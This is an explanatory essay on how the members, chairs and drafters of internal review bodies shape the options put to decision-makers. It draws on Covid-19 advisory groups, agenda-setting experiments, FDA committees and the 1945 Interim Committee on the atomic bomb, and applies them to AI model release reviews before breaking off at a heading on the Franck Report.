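# How internal review bodies shape the options put to decision-makers on risky deployments

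## How a review body can narrow a choice

An internal review body is a group within an organisation, or appointed by it, that examines a proposed action and advises the decision-maker. The decision-maker is the person or board with authority to approve, change or refuse the action. Governments have convened review bodies before using a new weapon, widening a war or launching a spacecraft. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use them before releasing a model. For a launch or a release, the final choice of whether to proceed is called the go/no-go decision.

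Most review bodies only advise. They have influence because a president or chief executive seldom has time to work out what could be done, and starts from a paper or a briefing. The courses of action it describes as available are the option set. If the staff argued over five courses and the paper describes three, the decision-maker chooses among three and may never hear of the other two. Political scientists have worried about this for more than fifty years. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argued that besides having advisers who disagree, an executive has to make sure that every option worth considering has an advocate, and has to make up for some advocates' weaker resources.

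Three things shape a review body. Its terms of reference are the written question it must answer and the limits on that question. Its chair runs the meetings, sets the order of business and states the conclusion. Its drafter writes the paper that the decision-maker reads, and is often a junior official who is not named on it.

A body is self-commissioned when the decision-maker, or the organisation the body advises, set it up, chose its members and gave it its question. This is not improper, and most advice inside any organisation comes this way. A body can also be partly self-commissioned. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the inquiry independent and adds that its terms of reference were set by Boris Johnson, the prime minister whose decisions it went on to examine. The government supplied the question, while a former judge controlled the hearings and the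 findings. In a fully self-commissioned body, the same people choose the question, the members and the chair, and a member may reasonably wonder what the exercise is for. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter on American science advisers from the Nixon years, describes an adviser who must work out whether officials want his advice or want him to "legitimize" a decision.

### From the commission to the decision

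Britain's scientific advice during the Covid-19 pandemic is a good example because the inquiry questioned both the people who gave the advice and the people who received it. The main body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it, with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, as co-chair. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, followed the advice through nearly every stage at which an option can drop out.

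An option can drop out before anyone meets to discuss it, because nobody asks the review body to examine it. John Edmunds, who sat on SAGE's modelling sub-group, told the inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail. He had not been sure that politicians would accept anything so radical, so the modellers spent less time on it in early March 2020 than they should have. The government had not stated its objectives or red lines, and the scientists guessed what they were, although no minister had ruled out lockdown. A review body can partly avoid this problem if it is allowed to set some of its own questions. The Scottish government's Covid-19 advisory group gave unrequested advice on eight occasions, though its chair estimated that about 80% of its advice was commissioned.

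The choice of members can narrow the options in much the same way. Vallance and Whitty drew up SAGE's first list of invitees with the group's secretariat, and Vallance conceded a tendency to pick experts who were already "known". One participant complained that modellers from two London institutions dominated the modelling sub-group. The Scottish group had no specialist in health economics or ethics. An option probably never comes up if the case for it rests on a discipline that no member represents. Whitty replied that a body with every possible interest on it becomes too large to argue properly. On George's account, a seat alone does little, because people on temporary groups also need enough weight and bargaining skill to make others deal with what they say.

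Members may also know of an option and keep quiet about it. A note in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* gives an example from the political scientist I. M. Destler. Only the US Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. The question of giving them up still did not reach the president, because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the bureaucratic consequences of recommending it. Destler gave a system of formal study requests from the White House much of the credit for President Nixon's eventual decision to renounce the weapons. A request for a study can therefore widen the options as well as narrow them. More often, advisers soften what they say to keep their access, and *The Advisor's Dilemma* describes committees that moderate or even alter their real view for that reason.

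An option can also disappear when it is merged with another. In the summer of 1966, a group of prominent American scientists argued in a secret report that the bombing of North Vietnam did not work. They proposed replacing it with an electronic barrier, which they claimed would restrict supplies more effectively. The government built part of the barrier but kept bombing, so the barrier supplemented the bombing instead of replacing it. One of the study's leaders later resigned from all his advisory posts.

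A review body can also narrow a choice when it writes up its advice. SAGE's official output was its minutes, which the secretariat prepared and the co-chairs signed off as a statement of consensus. SAGE worked this way because a review of the 2009 swine flu response had asked for unified advice. As a result, the minutes left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling sub-group, told the inquiry that a single view gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options" and steers them down one route. He thought the process lacked recorded dissent, meaning a member's disagreement that is written down and passed on to the decision-maker.

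Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made a reasonable case for SAGE's consensus approach. He argued that a prime minister who received a range of scientific opinions would ask his two senior advisers which one to believe, and would end up acting on one person's view. Hallett accepted this and judged that the approach had, on balance, worked. But Van-Tam's argument supports giving decision-makers a single account of the evidence, not a single course of action, and Hallett went on to recommend that future minutes record how confident the group is and that advisers supply a menu of options.

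An option may appear in the paper and still have no chance of being chosen. Henry Kissinger, who ran the foreign policy process for Nixon, wrote in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation* that a department forced to offer choices will put its favourite between two absurd ones, so a president who knew nothing could keep his departments happy by always picking the middle option of three. That president has only one real option, although the paper lists three, and only the wording of the other two shows this.

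A review body's paper usually reaches decision-makers through a summary or a spoken briefing, and it can be hard to trace what was lost on the way. Whitty told the inquiry that he and Vallance conveyed the spread of opinion to the prime minister orally, which helped only those who were in the room or saw a good note of the meeting. Access was more restricted in Northern Ireland, where ministers outside the health department did not receive the minutes of the local scientific group, and two officials relayed its advice to them. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, said she still did not know whether those officials had been interpreting SAGE's material or passing on the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Hallett also found no evidence that ministers had asked to see the papers.

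Members of a review body are often no better informed, and those who never see the summary cannot object to what it leaves out. SAGE's behavioural scientists said their advice seemed to vanish and they had to guess its effect.

This places a lot of trust in whoever runs the process. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, describes the ideal as a neutral broker who reports every serious option faithfully and may then add his own view. Daalder and Destler point out that this is hard for the US national security adviser, who must both drive the process to a decision and represent other people's positions in full.

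At the last stage, the decision-maker may misread a sound paper. British ministers often mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under given assumptions, for forecasts. The decision also depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the decision-maker rejects the proposal. The people with doubts have to make the case if a launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, while the people who want to launch have to make the case if it needs approval. The same options can lead to different decisions under the two rules, and the paper may not mention which one applies.

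### Screening and skew

Part of a review body's job is to reject options that are illegal, unworkable or plainly worse than others, so a short list is not in itself a sign of poor review. A long list is not necessarily better. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes groups with so many competing recommendations that they cannot decide at all.

*The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public proposals, describes a proper way to screen options. Officials begin with a long list and test each option against stated criteria, such as whether it meets the objective and whether the public body can afford it. The recommended method is to break options into components, rate each component green, amber or red, and discard the reds. Officials write a brief paragraph explaining every rating. About five options go forward, so that leaders get real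 choices and not "a single pre-determined outcome". One of the five is always business as usual, even when it fails the criteria, because it is the benchmark for the rest. Officials must describe it fairly, since exaggerating its cost would make any new action look good.

The recommended short list typically includes a preferred option, a less ambitious version and a more ambitious one. This closely resembles the trick Kissinger described, in which the preferred option is placed between two that no sensible person would choose. Both can offer the same number of options, but the alternatives on the recommended short list are supposed to be ones a sensible person might choose, and a reader can check the recorded reasons.

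Skew is a consistent bias in the options that comes from who sat on the body, who chaired it or who wrote the paper, rather than from the evidence. The test is whether a different chair or drafter with the same evidence would have sent up a different list. Nobody can run that test on a past decision, so the judgement has to rest on signs: whether the body applied the same standard to the option it dropped as to the one it kept, whether it wrote down a reason at the time, and whether the bias recurred and kept favouring what the chair or the sponsoring department wanted. A single odd omission may be due to haste. Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have been unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis.

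*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024) examined Britain's preparations before the pandemic. According to a summary by The Independent, it found that ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion and policy options, and that advisory groups lacked the freedom to dissent. This is a serious finding about the process, but it is a general one. To call it skew, we would also need to know which options were missing and why.

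### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare a wartime committee with a company's safety review.

1. Which options did someone inside raise? Only options that a participant put forward at the time count, since hindsight can always supply more. This has a cost. If nobody dared to raise an option, as may have happened with lockdown in the first days of March 2020, the record contains no trace of it, and the earliest narrowing is the easiest to miss.
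2. Which options reached the decision-maker, and in what words? The best evidence is the paper itself, next to earlier drafts or minutes. A later memory of what someone said in a briefing is much weaker.
3. Who appointed the body, who chaired it and who drafted its paper? The answers show who had the opportunity to tilt the option set. They do not show that anyone took it.
4. Did a rejected option arrive by another route? Pfiffner observes that advisers who distrust the official summary find back channels. Leaders also go looking: in September 2020 Johnson held a meeting with scientists who dissented from the mainstream advice. If the option got through anyway, the body narrowed its own paper and not the leader's choice.
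5. Did the decision-maker already want the result? If so, the narrow paper may have followed the decision. Pfiffner attributes the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely to President George W. Bush's own will, which overcame serious reservations from his secretary of state. A better option set might have changed little.

The release of a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable of its time, resembles a government launch or weapons decision. Specialists test a system against a deadline, a review body reads the results, and a senior person decides whether to go ahead with a risk that falls partly on outsiders. In both settings, the people who understand the system best are often the ones who built it. But a company that waits may lose customers to a rival, and the executive responsible for safety may also be responsible for revenue. Companies also release models repeatedly, so the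 wording of one review can become the template for the next. They usually have more options than releasing or not releasing. They can limit who gets access, release in stages, or add safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm from a model's dangerous capabilities. Narrowing is therefore more likely to affect the conditions of a release than whether it happens. For anyone studying these decisions, the largest difference is how much of the record becomes public. Governments eventually open archives, and public inquiries can compel witnesses. A company seldom has to publish its minutes, and outsiders depend on its own reports, leaks, and testimony from former staff, so finding no sign of skew at a company is weak evidence that there was none.

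## What models, experiments and committee records show

Much of what we know about review bodies comes from former officials like Kissinger, who had watched departments write option papers for years when he made his remark about the middle option. Economists and psychologists have tried to check such observations by modelling what a drafter or chair could achieve, watching groups of students make choices, and counting votes on real committees. Hardly any of this work concerns weapons, spacecraft or AI models. Most of it also measures what a group finally chose rather than the list of options it sent to somebody else.

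### Drafting

The standard model of a drafter's power comes from American school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered a district where officials propose a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If most residents vote no, the district gets a fallback budget that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's figure or nothing at all. Each resident has an ideal budget and votes for whichever is closer to it, the proposal or the fallback. The officials want to spend as much as possible and know what residents want, so they propose the largest budget that half of the residents will accept.

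As long as the fallback budget is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and may well increase it, because residents who face closed schools will agree to more spending than they would like. Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd conclusion that most residents may be better off if officials can levy some tax without a vote, since the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

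The same reasoning applies to a single decision-maker. Suppose she wants *t* weeks of extra testing before a launch and will get *f* weeks if she rejects the proposal. If she dislikes too much testing as much as too little, she accepts a proposal of *x* weeks whenever |*x* − *t*| is smaller than |*f* − *t*|.

Say she wants 4 weeks and the fallback is launch on schedule, with 0 extra weeks. A drafter who thinks a short check is plenty can propose 1 week. That is 3 weeks less than she wants, but the schedule is 4 weeks less, so she accepts. A drafter who distrusts the system can propose nearly 8 weeks, and she accepts that too. Her choice is sensible both times, and yet the two drafters get results almost 7 weeks apart. Other fallbacks give the drafter more room or less:

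| If she rejects the paper | Proposals she prefers to that |
|---|---|
| Launch on schedule (0 weeks) | More than 0 and less than 8 weeks |
| Launch after 2 weeks | More than 2 and less than 6 weeks |
| Launch after 4 weeks | None |
| Hold for 12 weeks | Anything from 0 to just under 12 weeks |

As the last row shows, a drafter who wants no further testing can get that outcome if refusing to sign means a 12-week hold. Requiring a signature before any launch can therefore be less cautious than it sounds.

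The model leaves out that a president, unlike residents voting in a referendum, can send the paper back and ask for a 4-week option. It therefore fits best when there is no time for another draft or the decision-maker does not know that 4 weeks is feasible, both of which are plausible just before a launch. The model may understate a drafter's power in one respect. Romer and Rosenthal's officials cannot change the fallback, but a drafter usually describes it to the decision-maker and can make a delay sound ruinous or a launch on schedule sound routine.

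People also resist lopsided offers more than the model assumes. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control: Imposition or Bargaining?*, Eavey and Miller (1984) tested the model on laboratory committees. The only member who could make proposals pulled the results towards what he wanted, but the outcomes looked more like bargains than dictated settlements.

A drafter who has to list several options can still influence the choice by selecting which ones appear alongside the favourite. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this on 372 students in marketing courses at three American universities. They chose among products that differed on two attributes, such as price and picture quality for televisions. An option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the middle one, a pattern called the compromise effect. The difference was statistically significant in nine of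 eleven cases. A $299 television, for example, got 23% of choices when it was not in the middle and 48% when it was.

For some of the products, Simonson described an extra alternative and told students they could not have it. Half of them chose an apartment 6 miles away over one that was farther away but in better condition. When he added a third that was closer, shabbier and unavailable, the 6-mile apartment's share rose to 66%. So an option can change a decision even if everyone knows it cannot be chosen. This matters for papers that set a favoured course beside more extreme ones. The American strategy paper NSC-68 did this with its four courses in 1950, and a Vietnam working group did it with Options A, B and C in 1964.

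Simonson also tested the effect of adding a plainly worse option, which is closer to the absurd alternatives that Kissinger described. When people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, 31% chose the cheap beer. That share rose to 43% when the list included a third beer that was plainly worse than the cheap one, and fell to 19% when the third beer was plainly worse than the expensive one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it appears when researchers describe products with numbers and mostly disappears when people see or try them. That limits its importance for shopping, but a leader who reads a briefing paper has only the description.

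The evidence is mixed on whether having to defend a choice, as leaders do, draws people more strongly to the middle option. In a pilot with 147 students, the compromise effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their choices to the class. In the main study, the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant, although the attraction effect was larger among those who expected to justify their choices. Simonson's theory is that people look for easy reasons when they are unsure what they want, so a leader with firm views should be harder to move.

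There is less evidence from real committees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes outside experts to vote on written questions about new drugs. Daval and colleagues studied 409 of these meetings from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They noticed that the wording varied substantially even when the underlying question was the same, such as whether to approve a drug. They thought this might have influenced the votes but did not measure the effect. When the agency and its advisers disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval. It also consulted them less often over the period. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets this as a sign that the agency chooses strategically when to consult them. An organisation that can choose whether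 to consult its advisers may not need to reword a question to avoid an unwelcome answer.

### Chairing

A chair can influence a result just by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three members of a review body rank three options for a new AI model:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Release | Limited release | Delay |
| Head of security | Limited release | Delay | Release |
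| Researcher | Delay | Release | Limited release |

The researcher may rank limited release last because she thinks it would leak anyway and would keep outside experts from studying the model. Each option now loses to another by two votes to one. Release beats limited release, limited release beats delay, and delay beats release. These preferences form a cycle, so the majority has no consistent ranking of the three options.

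If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or limited release | Release | Release or delay | Delay |
| Limited release or delay | Limited release | Limited release or release | Release |
| Delay or release | Delay | Delay or limited release | Limited release |

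Members who see this coming can counter it by voting strategically. With the first order, the head of product ends up with delay, his worst outcome. If he instead votes for limited release in the first round, it wins that round and then beats delay, so he gets his second choice. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* summarises the theory that a person who sets the order has nearly dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely and much less over people who vote strategically. But this limit on the chair's power applies to agendas like the one above, in which options meet in pairs. Real committees often use other kinds of agenda, under which the chair's influence grows again even if everyone votes strategically.

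An option that would beat each of the others can be eliminated even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the researcher now prefers limited release to full release, and the head of security prefers full release to delay. Limited release would then beat either alternative. But the chair first asks a reasonable-sounding question, whether to limit the release or to make a clean choice between full release and delay. The head of product and the researcher both vote for the clean choice because it includes their favourites. That eliminates limited release, and full release then beats delay.

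Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club whose members had to decide how many aircraft to buy and of what types. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) recounts that earlier discussion had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, that opinions were strong and divided, and that the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They designed one to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They then set up laboratory committees with agendas meant to produce particular winners, and mostly got those winners. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control the decision, but they did not know how wide that range was. The club's vote is a single case, and the people who designed its agenda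 had an interest in the result and knew a great deal about voting theory.

Later experiments suggest that members put up with this sort of thing. In Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*|

Chairs who controlled the order of a series of votes arranged it in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs were also more likely than ordinary members to return a favour. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob used subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to steer group decisions, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. If members cannot tell that a chair has steered them, a lack of complaints about a review body is weak evidence that its chair is not steering it.

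Many review bodies never vote, so what the chair says during the discussion may matter more than the order of business. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) trained some leaders of student teams to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. In *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model*, Leana (1985) studied 208 students in groups of four and also found that they discussed fewer alternatives when the leader promoted a preferred one. These experiments are more relevant here than most because they counted options. They do not isolate the effect of speaking first, since the directive leaders also discouraged discussion in other ways.

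The US Federal Reserve kept detailed records of what members of its interest-rate committee said, which gives researchers a rare chance to measure a chairman's influence among senior officials. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004), in *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, used the records from Arthur Burns's chairmanship in the 1970s to work out the interest rate each member wanted. They estimated that Burns's preference had a weight of roughly 40 to 50% in the decision, compared with about 8% if all twelve voting members had counted equally.

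Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Monetary Policy by Committee*. They fitted four models of decision-making to the interest-rate choices of five central banks, including the Federal Reserve. In one, the chairman controlled the agenda, much like Romer and Rosenthal's officials, and in another he decided alone. A third, in which any change needed broad agreement, fitted best at all five banks. The two results are partly compatible, because a chairman can have great influence over what members agree on. But he may also propose what he expects the committee to accept, which makes his influence look larger than it is.

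### Membership

People join a review body because they know different things, but groups are bad at using that knowledge. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was best on the full evidence. When every member had read all of it, 83% of groups chose him. In other groups, the experimenters divided his good points among the members, so he looked weaker to each of them. Together the four still had all the evidence, but only 24% of groups chose him in one version and 12% in another.

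Groups tend to discuss widely known facts partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. If a single engineer on a review body knows about a fault, the discussion will probably miss it even if nobody is hiding anything, and the chair's summary will then leave it out.

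This finding has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The experiments exaggerate the harm in one way, because researchers design the task so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, when on a real review body they may well point to the right one.

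Members can also have interests of their own, and the largest body of evidence on this comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the ratio was 4.97. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ detectably from members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

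If, for illustration, a member with no ties votes for the company 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to about 69%, and one of 4.97 to about 88%.

Two earlier and smaller studies had found no significant relationship, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). At the median, about 13% of the people at a meeting had a reported conflict. Even if all those ties were to the drug's maker alone, a 9-point shift among 13% of members would move the average vote by little more than one point. This may be why the research reported in Gaffney (2015), *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, found little practical effect on outcomes. A tie can sway the person who has it without changing what the committee decides. But when all the members of a small review body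 work for the company that built the product, there is no untied majority to outvote them.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from bias. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug, or those people may know more about it. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that industry ties may go together with expertise, and tries to estimate each member's skill separately from their bias. The same difficulty arises when engineers review their own system.

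Conflict-of-interest rules may also miss the ties that matter. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied these representatives on the FDA's drug committees. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form concentrates on ties that scientists tend to have, and the section that would cover an advocacy group takes up about 2% of it. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, but they note that at least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so a single representative could matter in a close one.

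### From student groups to senior officials

Drafting has the weakest direct evidence of the three influences. Researchers have analysed thousands of real committee votes to study membership, and the Federal Reserve's records to study chairing. The evidence on drafting consists of a model of school budgets, a set of consumer choices by students, and a remark that question wording might matter. Nobody seems to have compared a large number of official papers with the options that staff discussed beforehand and measured how the differences affected decisions, partly because drafts are hard to get hold of. Romer and Rosenthal could suggest a test in Oregon because state law set each school district's fallback budget by a formula based on its spending in 1916, so the fallback varied for reasons unrelated to the current proposal. Review bodies have no comparable rule. The weak evidence does not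 mean that drafting matters least, but the argument about it has to rely more on case studies.

Experiments with student groups could overstate or understate the effects among senior officials. The students are mostly strangers who meet once for an hour and lose nothing if they choose badly. Officials have staff who can find missing facts, time to reread a paper, and colleagues who will call afterwards to complain. These differences should make the effects weaker among officials. But advisers who contradict a leader can lose access, a risk students don't face, so I expect the experiments on directive leaders to understate the problem. The compromise effect probably shrinks among people who have argued about an issue for months.

 

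Experiments with professionals help to settle only one question, how groups share information. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen, Abbott and Franz (1996) gave members of teams of hospital doctors and medical students partly different information about the same patient. The teams still discussed shared facts more than unshared ones and raised them earlier. But the senior doctors who led the teams kept returning to unshared facts as the discussion went on, so an experienced chair can partly correct the problem.

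### Assigned dissent and multiple advocacy

The best-known remedy is the devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the proposal. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which half the group prepares a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and with consensus, in which the group talks until it agrees. The participants were business students working on a company's strategy. Expert judges rated the recommendations from both adversarial methods above those from consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing hidden assumptions to light. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and more willing to work together again, which may explain why organisations do not use the other methods more. Dialectical inquiry also gives a review body a second option, whereas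 a devil's advocate may only add objections to the existing one.

An assigned devil's advocate may not be very convincing if everyone knows that he is playing a part. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, from the same year and largely the same team, people who heard a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held. An organisation can therefore appoint an advocate, record that it considered the opposing case, and become more confident in its original view. These results do not conflict with those of Schweiger and colleagues, who compared assigned criticism with none. Assigned criticism is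 better than no criticism but less effective than sincere dissent.

In 1972, Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which every serious option has an advocate who believes in it. It requires rough equality between the advocates, enough participation by the president to keep the process honest, and time for a real debate. A custodian, normally the national security adviser, would oversee the process by strengthening weak advocates, bringing in new ones and finding independent sources of information. George also listed signs that the process had failed, such as advisers settling their differences beforehand and bringing the president a unanimous recommendation, or nobody defending an unpopular option.

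Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole, and doing so would be hard. George based his support for it on historical cases, where the effect of good procedure is hard to separate from that of an easier problem or a more capable president. The experiments support parts of it. Stasser and Titus's students needed someone to draw out what each of them knew, and Nemeth's results support using advocates who believe their case rather than people playing a role.

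Destler replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with a comment on the scheme's "limits and costs". The scheme takes up the president's time, and giving advocates equal resources means paying for staff whose advice will mostly be rejected. A president who is trying to push a policy through reluctant departments may not want to equip them to fight it. The president can also dismiss the custodian, who is supposed to protect him from a narrow choice. If the president has already made up his mind, the custodian can insist on a fair hearing for the alternatives only as long as the president lets him.

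## The Interim Committee and the atomic bomb, 1945

In early May 1945, Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise President Harry Truman on atomic energy until a permanent body replaced it. Stimson chaired the committee and personally took its conclusions to Truman. He was also responsible for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Some of the project's scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited first, but the committee and its scientific advisers considered and rejected that idea twice in three weeks.

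### The members and their question

*The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) lists eight members of the Interim Committee, including Stimson himself. George Harrison, an insurance company president and Stimson's consultant, chaired meetings when Stimson was away. James Byrnes, who then held no office but soon became secretary of state, represented Truman. Ralph Bard was under secretary of the navy, and William Clayton was assistant secretary of state for economic affairs. The other three, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, held senior posts in the government's wartime science organisations. Stimson counted Bush and Conant among his chief advisers on the bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, an army lieutenant, was the committee's secretary.

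A Scientific Panel of four physicists assisted the committee. They were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory and later chaired the General Advisory Committee that considered the hydrogen bomb; Enrico Fermi; Ernest Lawrence; and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. All four had held important positions in the project from the start. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), one reason for creating the Panel was to appease project scientists unhappy about military use of the bomb.

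Several people with strong views on how to end the war had no seat on the Interim Committee. Senior admirals thought that bombing and a naval blockade could defeat Japan without an invasion. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, wanted to promise the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. In its history of the decision, the U.S. Army (1957) found no sign that Truman asked the military or naval staffs for their views on using the bomb. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, attended some of the committee's meetings but were not members.

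The committee's official task was to report on "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to recommend arrangements for research and legislation after the war. The wording does not mention whether or how to use the bomb. Later accounts describe a broader task. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* adds the proper use of the weapon in wartime, and the Army's history adds whether to use it at all. The committee did discuss use, but apparently nobody ever asked it in writing whether the United States should drop the bomb.

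Groves later said that Stimson had set up the committee "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the public and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves is not an ideal witness; in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein describes one of Groves's later interviews about the bombing as self-justifying to a fault. But the remark fits the committee's official task, which mentioned publicity but not the decision itself.

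By this time the military had been preparing an attack for months. Officers had drawn up a list of possible targets in Japan by the end of 1944, and a squadron of bombers was training to deliver the bomb. In the spring of 1945 Groves set up a Target Committee of officers and scientists to choose among cities. It looked for urban areas more than three miles across that other bombers were unlikely to attack before August, so that the damage from the new weapon would be easy to measure. On 10 May, the day after the Interim Committee first met, the Target Committee gave Kyoto and Hiroshima its highest rating.

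The museum lists six uses of the bomb under consideration that spring:

- as a tactical weapon to support an invasion of Japan
- as a demonstration before observers
- as a demonstration against a military target
- against a military target
- against a city, with a warning
- against a city, without a warning

The list covers only ways of using the bomb, so it leaves out not using it, as well as the diplomatic options other officials were working on, such as Joseph Grew's proposal to promise Japan that it could keep its emperor.

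### From a lunch discussion to the White House

The committee and the Panel met together on 31 May. They discussed the bomb's development, secrecy, whether to tell the Soviet Union, the likely effect on Japan, and "undesirable scientists", according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a guide to the declassified records. Stimson urged everyone to speak freely. Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender, and the group discussed and rejected the idea over lunch, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. The sessions ran from 10:00 to 1:15 and from 2:15 to 4:15, so the lunch discussion could have lasted about an hour at most.

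The group feared that the bomb might fail to explode in a demonstration, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. A demonstration would also use up the shock of a first attack. Stimson later added that the planned test in New Mexico could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height, and that there were no bombs to waste.

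These were serious objections, but some applied only to a demonstration over Japan that was announced in advance. Japan could not have moved prisoners to a desert in the United States, for example. The shortage of bombs was real, but it would have caused a delay of weeks, not months. According to a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, one bomb of the tested type was expected by about 6 August, a second by about 24 August and perhaps three more in September. A bomb of a different, untested design would also be ready in early August. The invasion was planned for 1 November, but people were dying every week in the meantime.

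On 1 June the committee heard from executives of four companies that worked on the project. It then unanimously recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without prior warning, and on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Three days earlier Marshall had warned John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, about the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) describes Marshall as the only high-level official with recorded pre-Hiroshima doubts about using the bomb on cities. That seems slightly too strong, because Stimson expressed some unease to Truman a week after Marshall's warning.

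Stimson gave Truman the committee's conclusions on 6 June. Byrnes, as the president's representative, could have told him sooner. According to the Department of Energy, Stimson said the committee wanted to keep the bomb secret until Japan had been hit, and to attack as soon as possible and without warning. Accounts of the meeting do not mention a demonstration. Truman relied heavily on conversations like this one. At his first full briefing on the bomb, in April, he complained that he did not like to read papers, and Groves's 23-page report had to fit into a meeting of no more than 45 minutes.

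Truman may also have misunderstood the target. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that it would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not at women and children. Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely believed this. Other historians have suggested that he was deceiving himself. If Wellerstein is right, Truman approved something different from what the committee had recommended, since its members had expressly discussed workers' houses.

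### The Franck Report

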